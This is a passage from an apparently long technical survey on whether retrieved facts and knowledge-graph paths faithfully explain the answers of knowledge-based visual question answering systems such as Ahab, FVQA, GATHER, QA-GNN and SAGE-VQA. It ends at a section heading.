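# Retrieved Knowledge as an Explanation for Answers to Visual Questions

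## Questions a picture cannot answer, and what would explain the answers

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about a picture, asked in ordinary language. Some questions, such as how many giraffes there are, can be answered from the picture alone. Others require a fact that the picture does not show, and researchers call answering these knowledge-based visual question answering (KB-VQA). *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph containing a fire hydrant and the question "What can the red object on the ground be used for?" The system answers "Firefighting" and prints a supporting fact below it, the stored fact that it treats as the one needed: people can use a fire hydrant for fighting fires.

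A system can recognise the red object in the picture as a hydrant, but the picture does not show what hydrants are for. The supporting fact supplies that information. When it is printed beside the answer, the fact also looks like the reason for the answer. Sometimes it is, but a different system could print the same fact there even though it had no effect on the answer.

The hydrant fact comes from a knowledge base, a store of facts that a program can search. Wang and colleagues store each fact as a triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them. For example, the triple (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees) supports the answer "cat" when someone asks which animal in a picture can climb trees. Because the same thing appears in many triples, a large set of them forms a network called a knowledge graph, with the things as nodes and the relations as links. The knowledge graphs used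 for FVQA hold common-sense relations such as (Lighthouse, UsedFor, SignalingDanger), categories from Wikipedia, and comparisons such as (Giraffe, Taller, Rhino).

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *OK-VQA* that triples cannot hold everything people know, and they turned to ordinary text. One of their pictures shows a teddy bear, and the question is which American president is connected with it. A few sentences in Wikipedia explain that the toy was named after Theodore Roosevelt following a hunting trip in 1902.

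A system that works from text usually has a retriever, which searches a large collection for passages that seem relevant, and a reader, which answers from the picture, the question and those passages. The reader is now typically a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. *CLIMB* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves candidate passages, cuts them down to five that overlap little, and answers from the best three. With a small, 8-billion-parameter language model, it scored 34.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of questions about species and landmarks. A VLM built on the same language model scored 16.9% without passages.

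That second model had nothing to look up and still got about one question in six right. Training stores facts in a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and what a model can recall from them unaided is its parametric knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering Systems* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit knowledge, as opposed to the explicit knowledge in graphs and texts. It rates explicit knowledge as highly interpretable, because people can read it, and implicit knowledge as poorly interpretable. This is a fair rating of the knowledge, but it does not carry over to the answer, because a model with a readable passage in its input may still answer from its parameters.

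### Why the answer is right, and why the system gave it

A person who sees the answer "Firefighting" next to the hydrant fact may want to know why the answer is right. The fact explains this well, because if hydrants are for fighting fires and the red object is a hydrant, the answer is correct. Anyone can follow this argument without knowing what sort of machine produced the answer. In this sense, a text supports an answer if the text, when true, gives good reason to accept the answer.

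The same person may instead want to know why the system said "Firefighting" rather than something else, which is a question about the system itself. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reports what produced the model's answer. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), warns against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation" for the task, because a good argument for an answer doesn't depend on how any model decides.

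Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to people, is easy to mistake for either of these properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast plausibility with faithfulness, and later work often quotes them, including *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on explanations in vision-language tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about text-only systems and took the two terms from earlier papers. They added the demand that researchers evaluate the two separately, for a practical reason. A judge might receive a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect how the model reached the prediction. In their view, that may be the worst case of all, because the judge will act on it.

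The hydrant example shows that an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a VLM was trained on many sentences about hydrants and would have answered "Firefighting" with no fact in its input. The retriever still supplies the hydrant fact, and the user sees it on the screen and is satisfied. The fact is plausible and supports the answer, but it is wrong as an account of where the answer came from. Researchers call this post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and then attaching a source or reason that did not produce it.

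A cruder model might answer "Firefighting" whenever the question contains the word "red", because the two often appeared together in its training data. An explanation that reported this habit would be entirely faithful, but it would give no reason to think that hydrants help put out fires, and few users would find it convincing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015) had already complained in *Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* that, with the neural systems of the day, nobody could tell whether an answer was based on the image or on how common that answer was in the training set.

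An explanation can also be plausible without supporting the answer. "Hydrants are a familiar sight on city streets, and many are bright red" sounds relevant, and a hurried user may accept it, but it contains no information about what a hydrant is for. A text can also support the answer without helping most people understand it. A line from an engineering manual about coupling a pumper to a pressurised outlet gives good reason to accept "Firefighting", but most people would not see why. Neither text is a faithful explanation if it had no influence on the model.

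An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. If the vision part of a system mistakes a hydrant for a postbox, and a search for the uses of postboxes returns "posting letters", then the postbox fact accurately explains part of what went wrong. Someone trying to repair the system would want that explanation.

The most worrying case is a model that already has the answer, because this is common. In *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that average adults could answer 70.8% of 500 random OK-VQA questions without a search engine. Facts that widely known are probably common in a model's training text too.

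The problem remains with harder questions. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 30,000 questions with different amounts of help. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model without help, scored 57.1% from the picture and question alone. It scored 79.7% when also given the names of the people or things in the picture, and 89.9% with the exact piece of evidence that contains the answer.

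The scores by question type are more informative than the totals because they show that the same model can need its evidence much more for some questions than for others. Some questions single out a person or thing by its appearance and ask for a fact about it. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 60.2% to 88.4% when given only the name, and the sentence containing the answer added just another point and a half. A system that printed that sentence beside each correct answer would always be offering good support, but in most cases the model could have answered without it. The scores do not show what the model does when the sentence is present. Other questions depend on a different photograph of the same subject, such as what someone wore at a particular event. On these, the name raised the score only from 57.0% to 57.5%, while the evidence raised it to 86.4%.

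### What the datasets record

Whether anyone can check an explanation depends partly on the test data. Only some of the six datasets common in KB-VQA research record the knowledge behind each answer. *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) includes rationales, in which crowd-workers explain in a sentence or two why an answer is correct and supply any necessary facts that the image lacks. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) marks the section of a Wikipedia page that contains each answer.

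| Dataset | What it supplies | Record of the knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The KB-VQA dataset (Wang and colleagues, 2015) | 2,402 questions from 23 templates, about 700 images | None, only a label for the level of knowledge |
| FVQA (Wang and colleagues, 2016) | 5,826 questions about 2,190 images | One supporting fact per question, as a triple |
| OK-VQA (Marino and colleagues) | 14,055 questions with no fixed knowledge source | None |
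| A-OKVQA (Schwenk and colleagues) | 24,903 questions on common sense and world knowledge | Three human-written rationales per question |
| InfoSeek (Chen and colleagues) | About 1.35 million questions generated from Wikidata triples, and 8,900 written by people | The entity in the picture, with a link to its Wikipedia article |
| Encyclopedic-VQA (Mensink and colleagues) | 221,000 question-answer pairs about species and landmarks | The Wikipedia section that supports the answer |

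InfoSeek is a borderline case. Deng and colleagues count it among the datasets that provide the relevant passages, while Ma and colleagues mark its answers as not traceable. They probably disagree about whether a link to a whole article is precise enough. Despite the KB-VQA dataset's name, slightly more than half of its questions are labeled "Visual" and need no outside knowledge.

Where supporting facts are recorded, they are usually good ones. For FVQA, at least two of three judges agreed that 97.6% of the questions require common-sense knowledge, and for those questions the judges found more than 99% of the supporting facts valuable for answering. This is strong evidence that the facts support the answers, but it is not evidence about any system, because people chose the facts before they wrote the questions.

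Mensink and colleagues write that a retrieved piece of knowledge gives attribution to the answer "by design", and that a controlled knowledge base lets researchers measure whether a model is right for the right reason. Their records allow this only in part. If a system answers correctly but displays a section that does not contain the answer, that section cannot be the whole reason. If it displays the section that the annotators marked, it has found the right text, but its reader component may still have answered from parametric knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat "by design" as a claim that still needs testing. They also advise against using human-provided correct labels to judge faithfulness, because those labels encode what a model should do.

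Rationales have the same limit. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations, most of them for text-only tasks, and points out that people write these explanations to justify the true answer. Researchers who score a model's explanation by its overlap with a human one are measuring plausibility.

### Removing, replacing and contradicting the knowledge

To test whether a piece of knowledge affected a model's output, researchers use an intervention test: they alter the knowledge, keep the picture and question fixed, and check whether the answer or the explanation changes. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models rather than for KB-VQA, argues for testing behaviour in this way because faithfulness has no agreed definition, and a complete account of a model's workings would have to interpret every activation value, which no reader could follow.

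The simplest alteration is to remove the fact. Write P(a | I, q, K) for the probability that the model gives answer a to question q about image I with knowledge K in its input, and let k be the one fact on display. The effect of removal is then

P(a | I, q, K) − P(a | I, q, K without k).

If removing the hydrant fact makes "Firefighting" much less likely, the answer depended on something about that fact's presence. If removing it changes nothing, the fact was not necessary, but the model may still have used it, because the fact and the model's memory may each have been enough alone.

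Work on text-only systems tests an explanation both by removing the displayed evidence and by keeping only that evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović call an explanation comprehensive if the rest of the input no longer yields the prediction, and sufficient if the explanation alone yields it. Researchers usually count an explanation that passes both tests as faithful. In KB-VQA, however, an explanation can easily pass the sufficiency test even if the model doesn't use it. A model that can answer the hydrant question from memory will answer it with the hydrant fact alone, with a fact about giraffes alone, or with nothing, so a pass means little unless the model is also tested with no knowledge supplied.

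Removing a fact also has a technical weakness. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* notes that deleting or blanking part of an input can produce an input unlike any in the training data, which may make the results unreliable. Replacing the fact partly avoids this problem because the input keeps its usual form. For example, the hydrant fact could be replaced with an equally long one about giraffes. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the original fact's content. If the answer changes, the content probably mattered, though the giraffe fact itself may have caused the change. Replacing the original fact with a paraphrase is a useful control, since the answer should stay the same.

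Replacement can also help show which part of a passage changed the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites research on model internals in which an intervention changed the output through a different pathway from the one credited. Similarly, deleting a passage about hydrants might change the answer because the word "hydrant" had helped the model identify the red object, while the statement about fighting fires made no difference. This is plausible given how much a bare name helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. A replacement passage that names the hydrant but omits its purpose would distinguish the effect of the name from that of the statement.

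The strongest alteration is to replace the true fact with one that contradicts it, such as (FireHydrant, UsedFor, WateringGardens). The supplied text then clashes with what the model learned in training, which is called a context-memory conflict. If the model answers "watering gardens", it almost certainly took the answer from the text, because neither the picture nor its training would suggest it. This is the most direct evidence that a reader can use what the retriever supplies. It does not prove that the true fact produced the original answer, because text and memory agreed in that case and either could have been responsible. If the model still answers "Firefighting", the text did not decide the answer, though the model may have processed the false fact and rejected it. If it also displays the gardening fact as its reason, its explanation and its answer come from different sources.

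All of these tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a system's displayed facts always produce its answers, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect nearly every method to fail so strict a standard. They propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. In KB-VQA, that would mean reporting how often the answer follows the knowledge, with separate figures for common subjects like fire hydrants, which any large model has read about, and obscure facts like the year a small church was completed.

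## Answers computed by running a query over facts

A retrieved fact is most likely to be the true reason for an answer when the system has no other source of answers. Ahab, a program built by Wang and colleagues in 2015, recognises the objects in a picture, sends a query to a knowledge graph and returns the result. It has no parametric knowledge about the objects that could have supplied the answer instead.

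### How Ahab gets from a picture to an answer

Ahab starts with ordinary image recognition. Its object detectors cover 224 classes, a scene classifier gives the three most likely scene types, and another network gives ten "attributes", a mix of actions, objects, sports and scenes. Ahab stores all of these as triples. For a photograph of a giraffe, it stores (Img, contain, Obj-1) and (Obj-1, name, ObjCat-giraffe). A third triple, (ObjCat-giraffe, same-concept, KB:Giraffe), connects the label to the entry for giraffes in DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. This link lets a single query search both the facts about the image and DBpedia.

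To turn the question into a query, Ahab then compares it with 23 templates, which are patterns of words with gaps. For example, a question about what the animal in the picture has in common with the zebra fits a template for common properties, with one gap for the animal and one for "zebra". Ahab looks for the animal among the detected objects, using any words about its size or position. It finds the zebra by comparing the word with the names of DBpedia entries, and Wikipedia's redirects help with synonyms and misspellings.

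Each template comes with a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching triples. Here the query finds every category that includes both giraffes and zebras, going no more than three steps up Wikipedia's category hierarchy. It returns "Herbivorous animals", "Animals" and "Megafauna of Africa" as the answer.

For many questions, Ahab also prints the path that connects the picture to the answer. Asked whether the giraffe picture is related to zoology, Ahab answers "Yes" and shows a chain from the giraffe through herbivorous animals and animals to zoology, along with a shorter chain from the attribute "zoo".

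Explanations like this are often called faithful by construction, because the same search produces both the answer and the explanation. Wang and colleagues did not run intervention tests, but the results are predictable from the queries, which they print in full. If someone changed the giraffe's recorded family to Felidae, Ahab would answer that the giraffe belongs to the cat family, because it has no other information to use. Deleting the entry would leave Ahab with no family to report.

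### What the examiners' ratings measured

Five examiners scored the answers from 1 ("Totally wrong") to 5 ("Perfect") without knowing where each answer came from, and a score above 3 counted as correct. By this measure, Ahab answered 69.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for a neural baseline and 92.0% for people.

The test gave Ahab an advantage over the baseline. People wrote the test questions by filling in the same 23 templates that Ahab recognises. The baseline had learned from a different set of questions, in which Wang and colleagues found none that required encyclopedic knowledge. The baseline got every question about an animal's taxonomic class wrong, while Ahab got 87.0% of them right. Ahab did much worse on questions that only required looking at the image. It named the right colour 29.8% of the time.

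Ahab produced reasons for 45% of the questions. Its designers had not written reasons for questions that can be answered from the pixels alone, where the reason would be something like "The corresponding pixels are brown". The examiners scored the reasons on the same scale and marked more than 80% of them correct. Wang and colleagues concluded from this that "the method is using valid reasoning".

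The examiners could judge whether a reason was right, but not whether it had produced the answer. They might have given the same marks if a neural network had guessed the answers and a person had then written reasons for them. Their ratings are evidence that the reasons support the answers, but they probably also reflect how plausible the reasons seemed.

The evidence that Ahab's reasons are faithful is in its code. This evidence applies equally to the reasons the examiners rejected, because a path can misdescribe the picture and still accurately record what Ahab did.

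### The link counts behind "related"

Even Ahab's reasons can leave out part of the calculation. Of the 2,402 test questions, 437 ask whether the image is related to some concept, or which object is most related to it. To answer them, Ahab gives each detected thing a score:

f = 50 × f₁ + f₂

The first term, f₁, is 1 if either the thing's or the concept's Wikipedia article links directly to the other, or if the concept is one of the thing's categories, and 0 otherwise. The second term, f₂, is the number of other entries that have links with both. Ahab counts an image as related to the concept if anything in it scores more than 50.

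The published reasons for questions about a single image do not show these numbers. In one example, the reason for connecting a picture with sleep consists of two arrows to "sleep", one from the attribute "bedroom" and one from the object "bed". An arrow might mean that the two articles link to each other, or that 51 other entries link with both, which is a much weaker reason.

A direct link is not enough by itself, because it scores exactly 50 and the rule requires more than 50. The chain from the giraffe to zoology needed at least one shared neighbour to produce a "Yes", but the printed reason does not mention one. This probably makes little difference for closely related things, which tend to share many neighbours. It matters more when there is no direct link and the number of shared neighbours alone decides the answer. DBpedia contained 162 million such links, and Wang and colleagues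 call the graph "somewhat overly-connected".

Ahab could easily print the missing numbers, as it does when it compares two pictures. When asked which picture is more related to transportation, it lists vehicles (145), road (142) and highway (112) for the right-hand picture, and furniture (14), office (14) and cat (7) for the left. It then compares the averages, 133 and about 12, which anyone can recalculate from the listed numbers.

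### FVQA: choosing one fact and reading off the answer

In 2016 the same five researchers built a new system to answer the questions in FVQA. Wang and colleagues had annotators base each question on a stored fact. An annotator picked something in a photograph and read the stored facts about it, written as sentences such as "Train is slower than plane". The annotator then chose a correct and relevant fact and wrote a question that required both the fact and the picture. The answer had to be one of the two things in the fact. In total, 38 volunteers wrote questions based on 4,216 different facts.

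Every question therefore gives one end of a fact and asks for the other. To answer it, the system must determine which of 13 kinds of relation the fact involves, whether the question is about an object, a scene or an action, and whether the answer is the thing in the picture or the other end of the fact. Only 32 combinations occur in the dataset, so a neural classifier assigns each question to one of 32 query types.

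The system's main worked example is a picture of a dog and a cat, with the question "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" The classifier chooses the type (CapableOf, Object, Image), which means that the system should look for something that an object can do and answer with the object. The query then searches for every pair X and Y that meets three conditions:

- X appears in this image.
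- X is an object.
- The knowledge graph contains the triple (X, CapableOf, Y).

The results include (Dog, CapableOf, PlayingFrisbee), (Cat, CapableOf, ChasingRats) and (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). To choose between them, the system removes very common words from the question, which leaves "climb trees", and measures how much these keywords overlap with each Y. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of different words in both together:

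s(W_Y, W_Q) = |W_Y ∩ W_Q| / |W_Y ∪ W_Q|

W_Y is the set of words in Y, and W_Q is the set of keywords from the question. Once the system reduces "climbing" and "climb" to the same form, the tree-climbing fact shares both of its words with the question and scores 2/2 = 1. The other two facts share none and score 0. The system selects the tree-climbing fact and takes its X, "cat".

### Right answers from facts that nobody annotated

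The system's first answer was correct for 56.91% of the test questions, compared with 43.14% for the best neural baseline and 77.99% for people who could consult any source. The system found the annotated supporting fact for only 41.12% of the questions. It therefore gave a correct answer with a different fact for at least 15.79% of the questions, which is more than a quarter of those it answered correctly.

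One explanation is that several facts can support the same answer. If the annotator chose (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees) and the system finds another entry describing cats as good climbers, the answer is still "cat" and the reason is just as good. That entry still counts as an error because the dataset records only one fact per question.

A mismatched fact may also give the right answer by luck. In about five out of six FVQA questions, the answer is something visible in the picture, which limits the possible answers. If the cat is the only animal detected, (Cat, HasA, Claw) also gives the right answer, although having claws is at best a hint that an animal can climb. A neural baseline given the pictures but not the questions still got 20.55% right. The published figures do not show how many of the mismatched facts were good alternatives and how many gave the right answer by luck.

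When Wang and colleagues gave the system the true query type, it answered 63.63% of the questions correctly and found the annotated fact for 56.31%. The gap between these two rates shrank from about 16 points to about 7, so more than half of the original gap came from searching for the wrong kind of fact.

The displayed facts are still faithful, because the system took its answer from the fact it selected, whether or not an annotator had chosen the same one. The 41% figure measures only agreement with the annotators.

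Wang and colleagues also built a combined system that lost this advantage. It took the highest-scoring answer from the query system and two neural networks, and accuracy rose to 58.76%. When a network supplies the answer, that answer isn't derived from a fact, so any fact shown with it would be a post-rationalization.

### What the displayed fact leaves out

The displayed fact explains only the last part of the process, from the search results to the answer. One test picture showed a horse, and the question was which animal in it could rest standing up. The detectors found a person and a cart but missed the horse. The system selected the fact "People can stand up for themselves" and answered "People". This fact did produce the answer, but a reader cannot tell from it that the system missed the horse.

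Some later visual question answering systems keep more of this uncertainty. According to *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), *Differentiable First-Order Logic* can reason over all the probabilities that the recognition networks produce, not just the most likely label for each object. A trace of that calculation could show that the label "person" was uncertain.

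The displayed fact also does not show which query type the classifier chose. The classifier's first choice was correct only 64.94% of the time, so the final system uses its top three. For a question about which object chills food, the classifier chose the relation IsA where the annotated fact used UsedFor. The system then found "An oven is a device to heat food" and answered "Oven". In their examples, Wang and colleagues print the query type next to the fact, which helps a reader locate the error. It does not explain why the classifier chose IsA, because the classifier is a neural network, and how it reaches its output is no more visible than in the baselines.

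The largest omission affects questions whose answer is not in the picture, such as what the fire hydrant can be used for. When the question refers to an object, the system uses words about position and size to identify it. If it then finds several facts of the right kind, it ranks the possible answers by how common they are in the training data, most common first, without comparing the facts with the question's keywords.

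In one example, the picture shows a kitchen and the question is what someone can do there. The system displays "A kitchenette is for cooking" and answers "Cooking", while the annotated answer was "Preparing food". The displayed fact supports the answer and helped the system reach it, but the system chose cooking over preparing food because cooking was the more common answer in training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that neural networks do the same. Users can't learn how the system made this choice from the displayed fact alone; they would have to read the method. The system answered 12.39% of these questions correctly, compared with 66.32% when the answer was in the picture.

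Faithfulness by construction therefore applies only to some steps. In FVQA, it covers searching for facts and reading the answer from the selected fact, but not recognizing objects or interpreting the question. It covers the choice between several facts only if the explanation reports how the system made that choice.

### Handling more kinds of question

Critics can argue that these systems can explain their answers only because they handle so few forms of question. Wang and colleagues themselves criticized Ahab for accepting only questions in a pre-defined format. Their classifier allows freer wording, but each FVQA question still depends on a single fact about something in the picture. They also excluded yes/no questions, because guessing would get half of them right. This narrow range limits how many people will see such explanations, but it does not make the explanations less faithful.

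Language models can now write the queries, which removes the need for fixed templates. Most of this work is on text-only systems. *MARS* (2026) describes one that turns a question into a SPARQL query and uses the query's result as its answer. In *KGVoyager* (2026), a language model searches an unfamiliar graph for suitable entities and relations, then tests draft queries and revises them based on the results.

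The executed query still accurately shows how the graph produced the final results. However, the instructions for *KGVoyager* tell the model to finish once the query "returns the expected results", so a model that has already memorized the answer could keep revising its query until that answer appears. The model's memory would then have determined which query it ran. This cannot happen with Ahab's fixed templates. A researcher could test for this influence by changing the relevant fact in the graph and checking whether the model returns the new result or rewrites the query to avoid it.

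For questions about images, researchers tried to keep the steps explicit by turning each question into a small program. One early system from 2018 listed the objects in an image with their attributes and positions, then ran the program on that list. It did very well on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes made of simple shapes, where questions need no outside knowledge. Neural module networks work similarly, but each step of the program is a small neural network with a label such as "attend" or "compare".

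Zhang, Jiang and Zhao (2022), in *Query and Attention Augmentation for Knowledge-Based Explainable Reasoning*, extended these networks to questions that need outside knowledge. Their system represents the picture as one graph and external facts as another. It breaks the question into steps, each with a search term. Two trained components, one for each graph, then replace these terms with more specific ones. The best version scored 68.74% on FVQA. Zhang and colleagues list the original FVQA system at 64.65%, but that is how often the correct answer was among its top three, and its first answer was correct 56.91% of the time.

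The replacement search terms make the explanation harder to interpret. In one example, the question asks what the place in the picture can be used for. The system replaces the original terms, "place" and "used", with "road" and "transport" for the external graph, then answers "Transport". During training, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the components for choosing terms close in meaning to the correct answer. The components do not have access to the correct answer when the system is in use, but they may have learned to predict it from the picture and the question. In that case, much of the decision is made before the program searches the facts, and the displayed steps mostly confirm it. The published tests show that the new terms improve accuracy, but not whether the components predict the answer in this way.

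The steps also differ from database queries in what they compute. Zhang and colleagues explain in their supplement that a module spreads numerical weights over both entire graphs and passes on a weighted mixture. They report a failure on a question containing the word "without", where the system answered "man" and the correct answer was "camel". They attribute the error to choosing facts by similarity of meaning, which handles negation poorly.

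A module labeled "compare" may not actually compare anything. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the intermediate outputs of module networks on two datasets, one with sentences about pairs of photographs and one with text only. The outputs differed from what the modules' labels implied, so the layout of the program was not a faithful explanation. Extra training on the intermediate steps and a more careful choice of modules made the networks much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy.

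### SAGE-VQA: executed steps and a written answer

*SAGE-VQA* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent system of this kind, adds tools, a knowledge graph and a memory of lessons from earlier questions to a general-purpose VLM without changing the VLM's parameters. The memory includes stored procedures, which are short programs for recurring calculations. The VLM produces some of the steps as text, and other software executes the rest.

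| Step | Carried out by | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image and choose what to look for | VLM | Generated text |
| Mark regions that may show the target | Segmentation model | Executed |
| Check whether a region shows the target | VLM | Generated verdict and confidence |
| Look up facts by name and by similar images | Graph database and image index | Executed |
| Run a stored procedure, when one applies | Program code | Executed |
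| Judge whether the evidence is sufficient | VLM | Generated score |
| Weigh the evidence and give the answer | VLM | Generated text |

The last row shows a major difference between SAGE-VQA and Ahab. Ahab's answer is the result of its query, sometimes after a simple calculation. In SAGE-VQA, the VLM receives the retrieved facts and the results of the procedures in its input, then writes an answer. Even if the log accurately records which facts the system retrieved and which code it ran, the answer may still have come from the VLM's parametric knowledge.

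In one of the paper's examples, a VLM's written reasoning disagrees with its answer. Asked how many people had their arms around a woman, the VLM without the surrounding system answered three, although it had noted only one embrace in its reasoning. With the full system, it correctly answered one. Shen and colleagues use the example to show that their system corrects errors, but it is also a reason not to assume that a written record determines the answer that follows it.

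On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the smallest version of the VLM scored 70.79% alone and 95.33% with the full system. Because the VLM could already answer most of the questions alone, a retrieved fact shown beside a correct answer may not have been needed to reach it. The system finished 97.97% of the questions after one round, so the score for whether the evidence was sufficient rarely led to a second.

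The best evidence that the executed steps matter comes from questions about measurements in scans of soil material. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. A larger VLM scored 29.30% alone and 87.50% with the system. The VLM evidently could not work out these measurements from the scans alone, so most of the correct answers must have depended on something the system added. The smallest VLM scored only 35.80% with the same system, which suggests that the tools help only if the VLM can use them well.

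These comparisons add or remove whole components, so they cannot show which item in the record produced a particular answer. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the record is faithful. One test would be to change the number that a stored procedure returns to match a different option and see whether the VLM chooses it.

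## Knowledge-graph paths and weights chosen by neural networks

A database query returns the facts that meet its conditions, so anyone who reads the conditions can see why a fact came back. Many systems instead use a neural network to score each fact or path. They still display knowledge from a graph, often as an inference path, a chain of links from something in the picture or question to the answer. A user can follow the path, but it does not show why the network scored it above the others.

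### How GATHER finds its paths

*Open-Set Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering with Inference Paths* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind called GATHER. It takes its knowledge from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts with 516,782 entities, any of which can be an answer. Most earlier systems could only choose from a few thousand answers that appeared in the dataset.

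GATHER cannot compare half a million entities in detail, so it first builds a smaller graph for each question. It matches the important words in the question with ConceptNet entities, leaving out ten very common words such as "picture". It also looks in ConceptNet for the objects in the image and the relations between them, which another program lists. The matched entities become the "key nodes", and GATHER adds entities one or two links away until the graph has up to 1,000 nodes. This graph contains a correct answer for about 72% of questions, and the later steps cannot recover one for the rest.

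GATHER then prunes the graph, usually to 100 nodes, by giving each node a score:

s_prune = θ × s_bfs + (1 − θ) × s_cos

The first term, s_bfs, reflects how close the node is to the key nodes. The second, s_cos, measures how similar the node is to the picture and question taken together. GATHER calculates this similarity by comparing a vector (a list of numbers) for the node with one from ViLBERT, a neural network that processes images and text jointly. The setting θ controls the balance between the two terms. Gan and colleagues set it to 0.3, which gives similarity more than twice the weight of closeness.

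Finally, GATHER takes random walks through the remaining graph to collect 200 paths, each starting at a key node and at most three steps long. A small network turns each path into a vector and combines it with vectors for the image and the question. GATHER scores the path by comparing the result with ViLBERT's joint vector. The last entity on each path is a candidate answer.

### Right endings, wrong routes

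The path scorer learns from examples of good and bad paths, but OK-VQA, the source of the questions, records only answers. Gan and colleagues matched those answers with ConceptNet entities, corrected the mistakes by hand and released the result as ConceptVQA, which has 8,505 training questions and 4,790 test questions. ConceptVQA does not record paths either, so during training GATHER treats every path that ends in a correct answer as good and every other path as bad.

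Under this rule, only a path's last node determines whether the path counts as good for a given question. The network can learn which last nodes suit the picture and question while ignoring the rest of the path.

In one published example, the question asks what type of bird is in a picture, and GATHER's top path is beach – sea – seagull, which is a sensible hint. Another path is lamp – leg – seagull, presumably because lamps and seagulls both have legs. Since this path also reaches the correct answer, it would count as equally good under the training rule.

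Another question is which military branch the men in a picture belong to. GATHER correctly answers "navy" and displays the path military – air force – navy. This path passes through the air force, a competing answer, and nothing in it favours the navy. If the picture provided a reason to choose the navy, such as the men's uniforms, the path leaves it out. For a question about the brand of a slipper, two of the four printed paths end in "flip-flop", which is not a brand. Gan and colleagues write that the reasoning starts from the words "slipper" and "brand", but none of the four paths contains "brand".

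GATHER's first answer was correct for 24.94% of the test questions. A ViLBERT classifier with no knowledge graph scored 38.78%, although it had only 4,025 answers to choose from. GATHER's wider choice of answers is meant to help with the 166 test questions whose answers never appear in the training data. GATHER placed a correct entity in its top ten for five of these (3.01%), while ViLBERT did so for none.

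The paths seem to add little accuracy. A version of GATHER that skips them and compares each node directly with the picture and question answered 22.72% of questions correctly. In the full system, ranking the nodes put a correct entity in the top ten for 49.47% of questions, and ranking the paths did so for 42.26%. Part of that gap may be because the random walks miss some answers.

When GATHER takes its answer from the highest-scoring path, that path helps produce the answer, as the selected fact does in the FVQA system. But the last node may determine the score almost alone. A researcher could test this by changing only the middle of a path. If beach – lamp – seagull scored as high as beach – sea – seagull, "sea" would not be part of the reason for the answer. Gan and colleagues compared several versions of their system but did not run this test.

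They acknowledge the underlying problem, writing that ConceptVQA "simply regards any path ended with the ground-truth as positive". They call their method of sampling paths rudimentary and say it does not make full use of the question's logic. They propose having people annotate the correct paths. This could make the explanations more faithful as well as more sensible, because two paths with the same ending could then have different labels, and the network would have to use the middle nodes to tell them apart.

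### Attention weights as explanations

Other systems process the whole retrieved graph at once, and researchers look for an explanation in the network's internal weights afterwards. These systems use a graph neural network (GNN), in which each node has a vector and repeatedly updates it with messages from its neighbours. In many GNNs, each message has an attention weight that controls how much it counts. Writing h for a node's vector, m for the messages and α for the attention weights, one round of updates is roughly

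new h = f(sum of α × m over the neighbours) + old h

where f is a small neural network. After several rounds, a node's vector reflects its surroundings as well as its own meaning.

*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used this method for text-only multiple-choice questions. For each answer choice, the system retrieves the part of ConceptNet around the concepts in the question and the choice, and keeps up to 200 nodes. It then adds a node for the text of the question and choice, links that node to the concepts they mention, and runs five rounds of updates.

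Yasunaga and colleagues explain an answer by starting from the added node and following the highest attention weights. In one example, the weights lead from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to the answer, "office building". In another, "sea" and "ocean" connect "crab" in the question with "salt water" in the answer. An earlier text-only system, KagNet, assigns attention weights to individual paths between question concepts and answer concepts.

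Researchers have built similar systems for pictures. According to Gan and colleagues, VQA-GNN passes messages over a graph built from the question and the image, and people can interpret it by reading its attention weights. They say MuKEA instead retrieves triples that combine images and text, and predicts the answer as if completing a knowledge graph.

Attention weights may not explain the answer. Chan, Xu and colleagues point out in *SALKG* that training never explicitly teaches the attention mechanism which parts of the graph to use. Training only rewards correct answers, so the mechanism can learn any weights that lead to them.

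The other reason is that the answer does not depend only on the graph. QA-GNN calculates the probability of a choice from three vectors: one from the language model that processes the question and choice, one from the added node after the five rounds, and one that summarizes the other nodes. The first vector goes to the final step without passing through the graph. If the language model's output already favours "salt water", QA-GNN can choose it whatever the weights on "sea" and "ocean" are.

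### Distorting the graph

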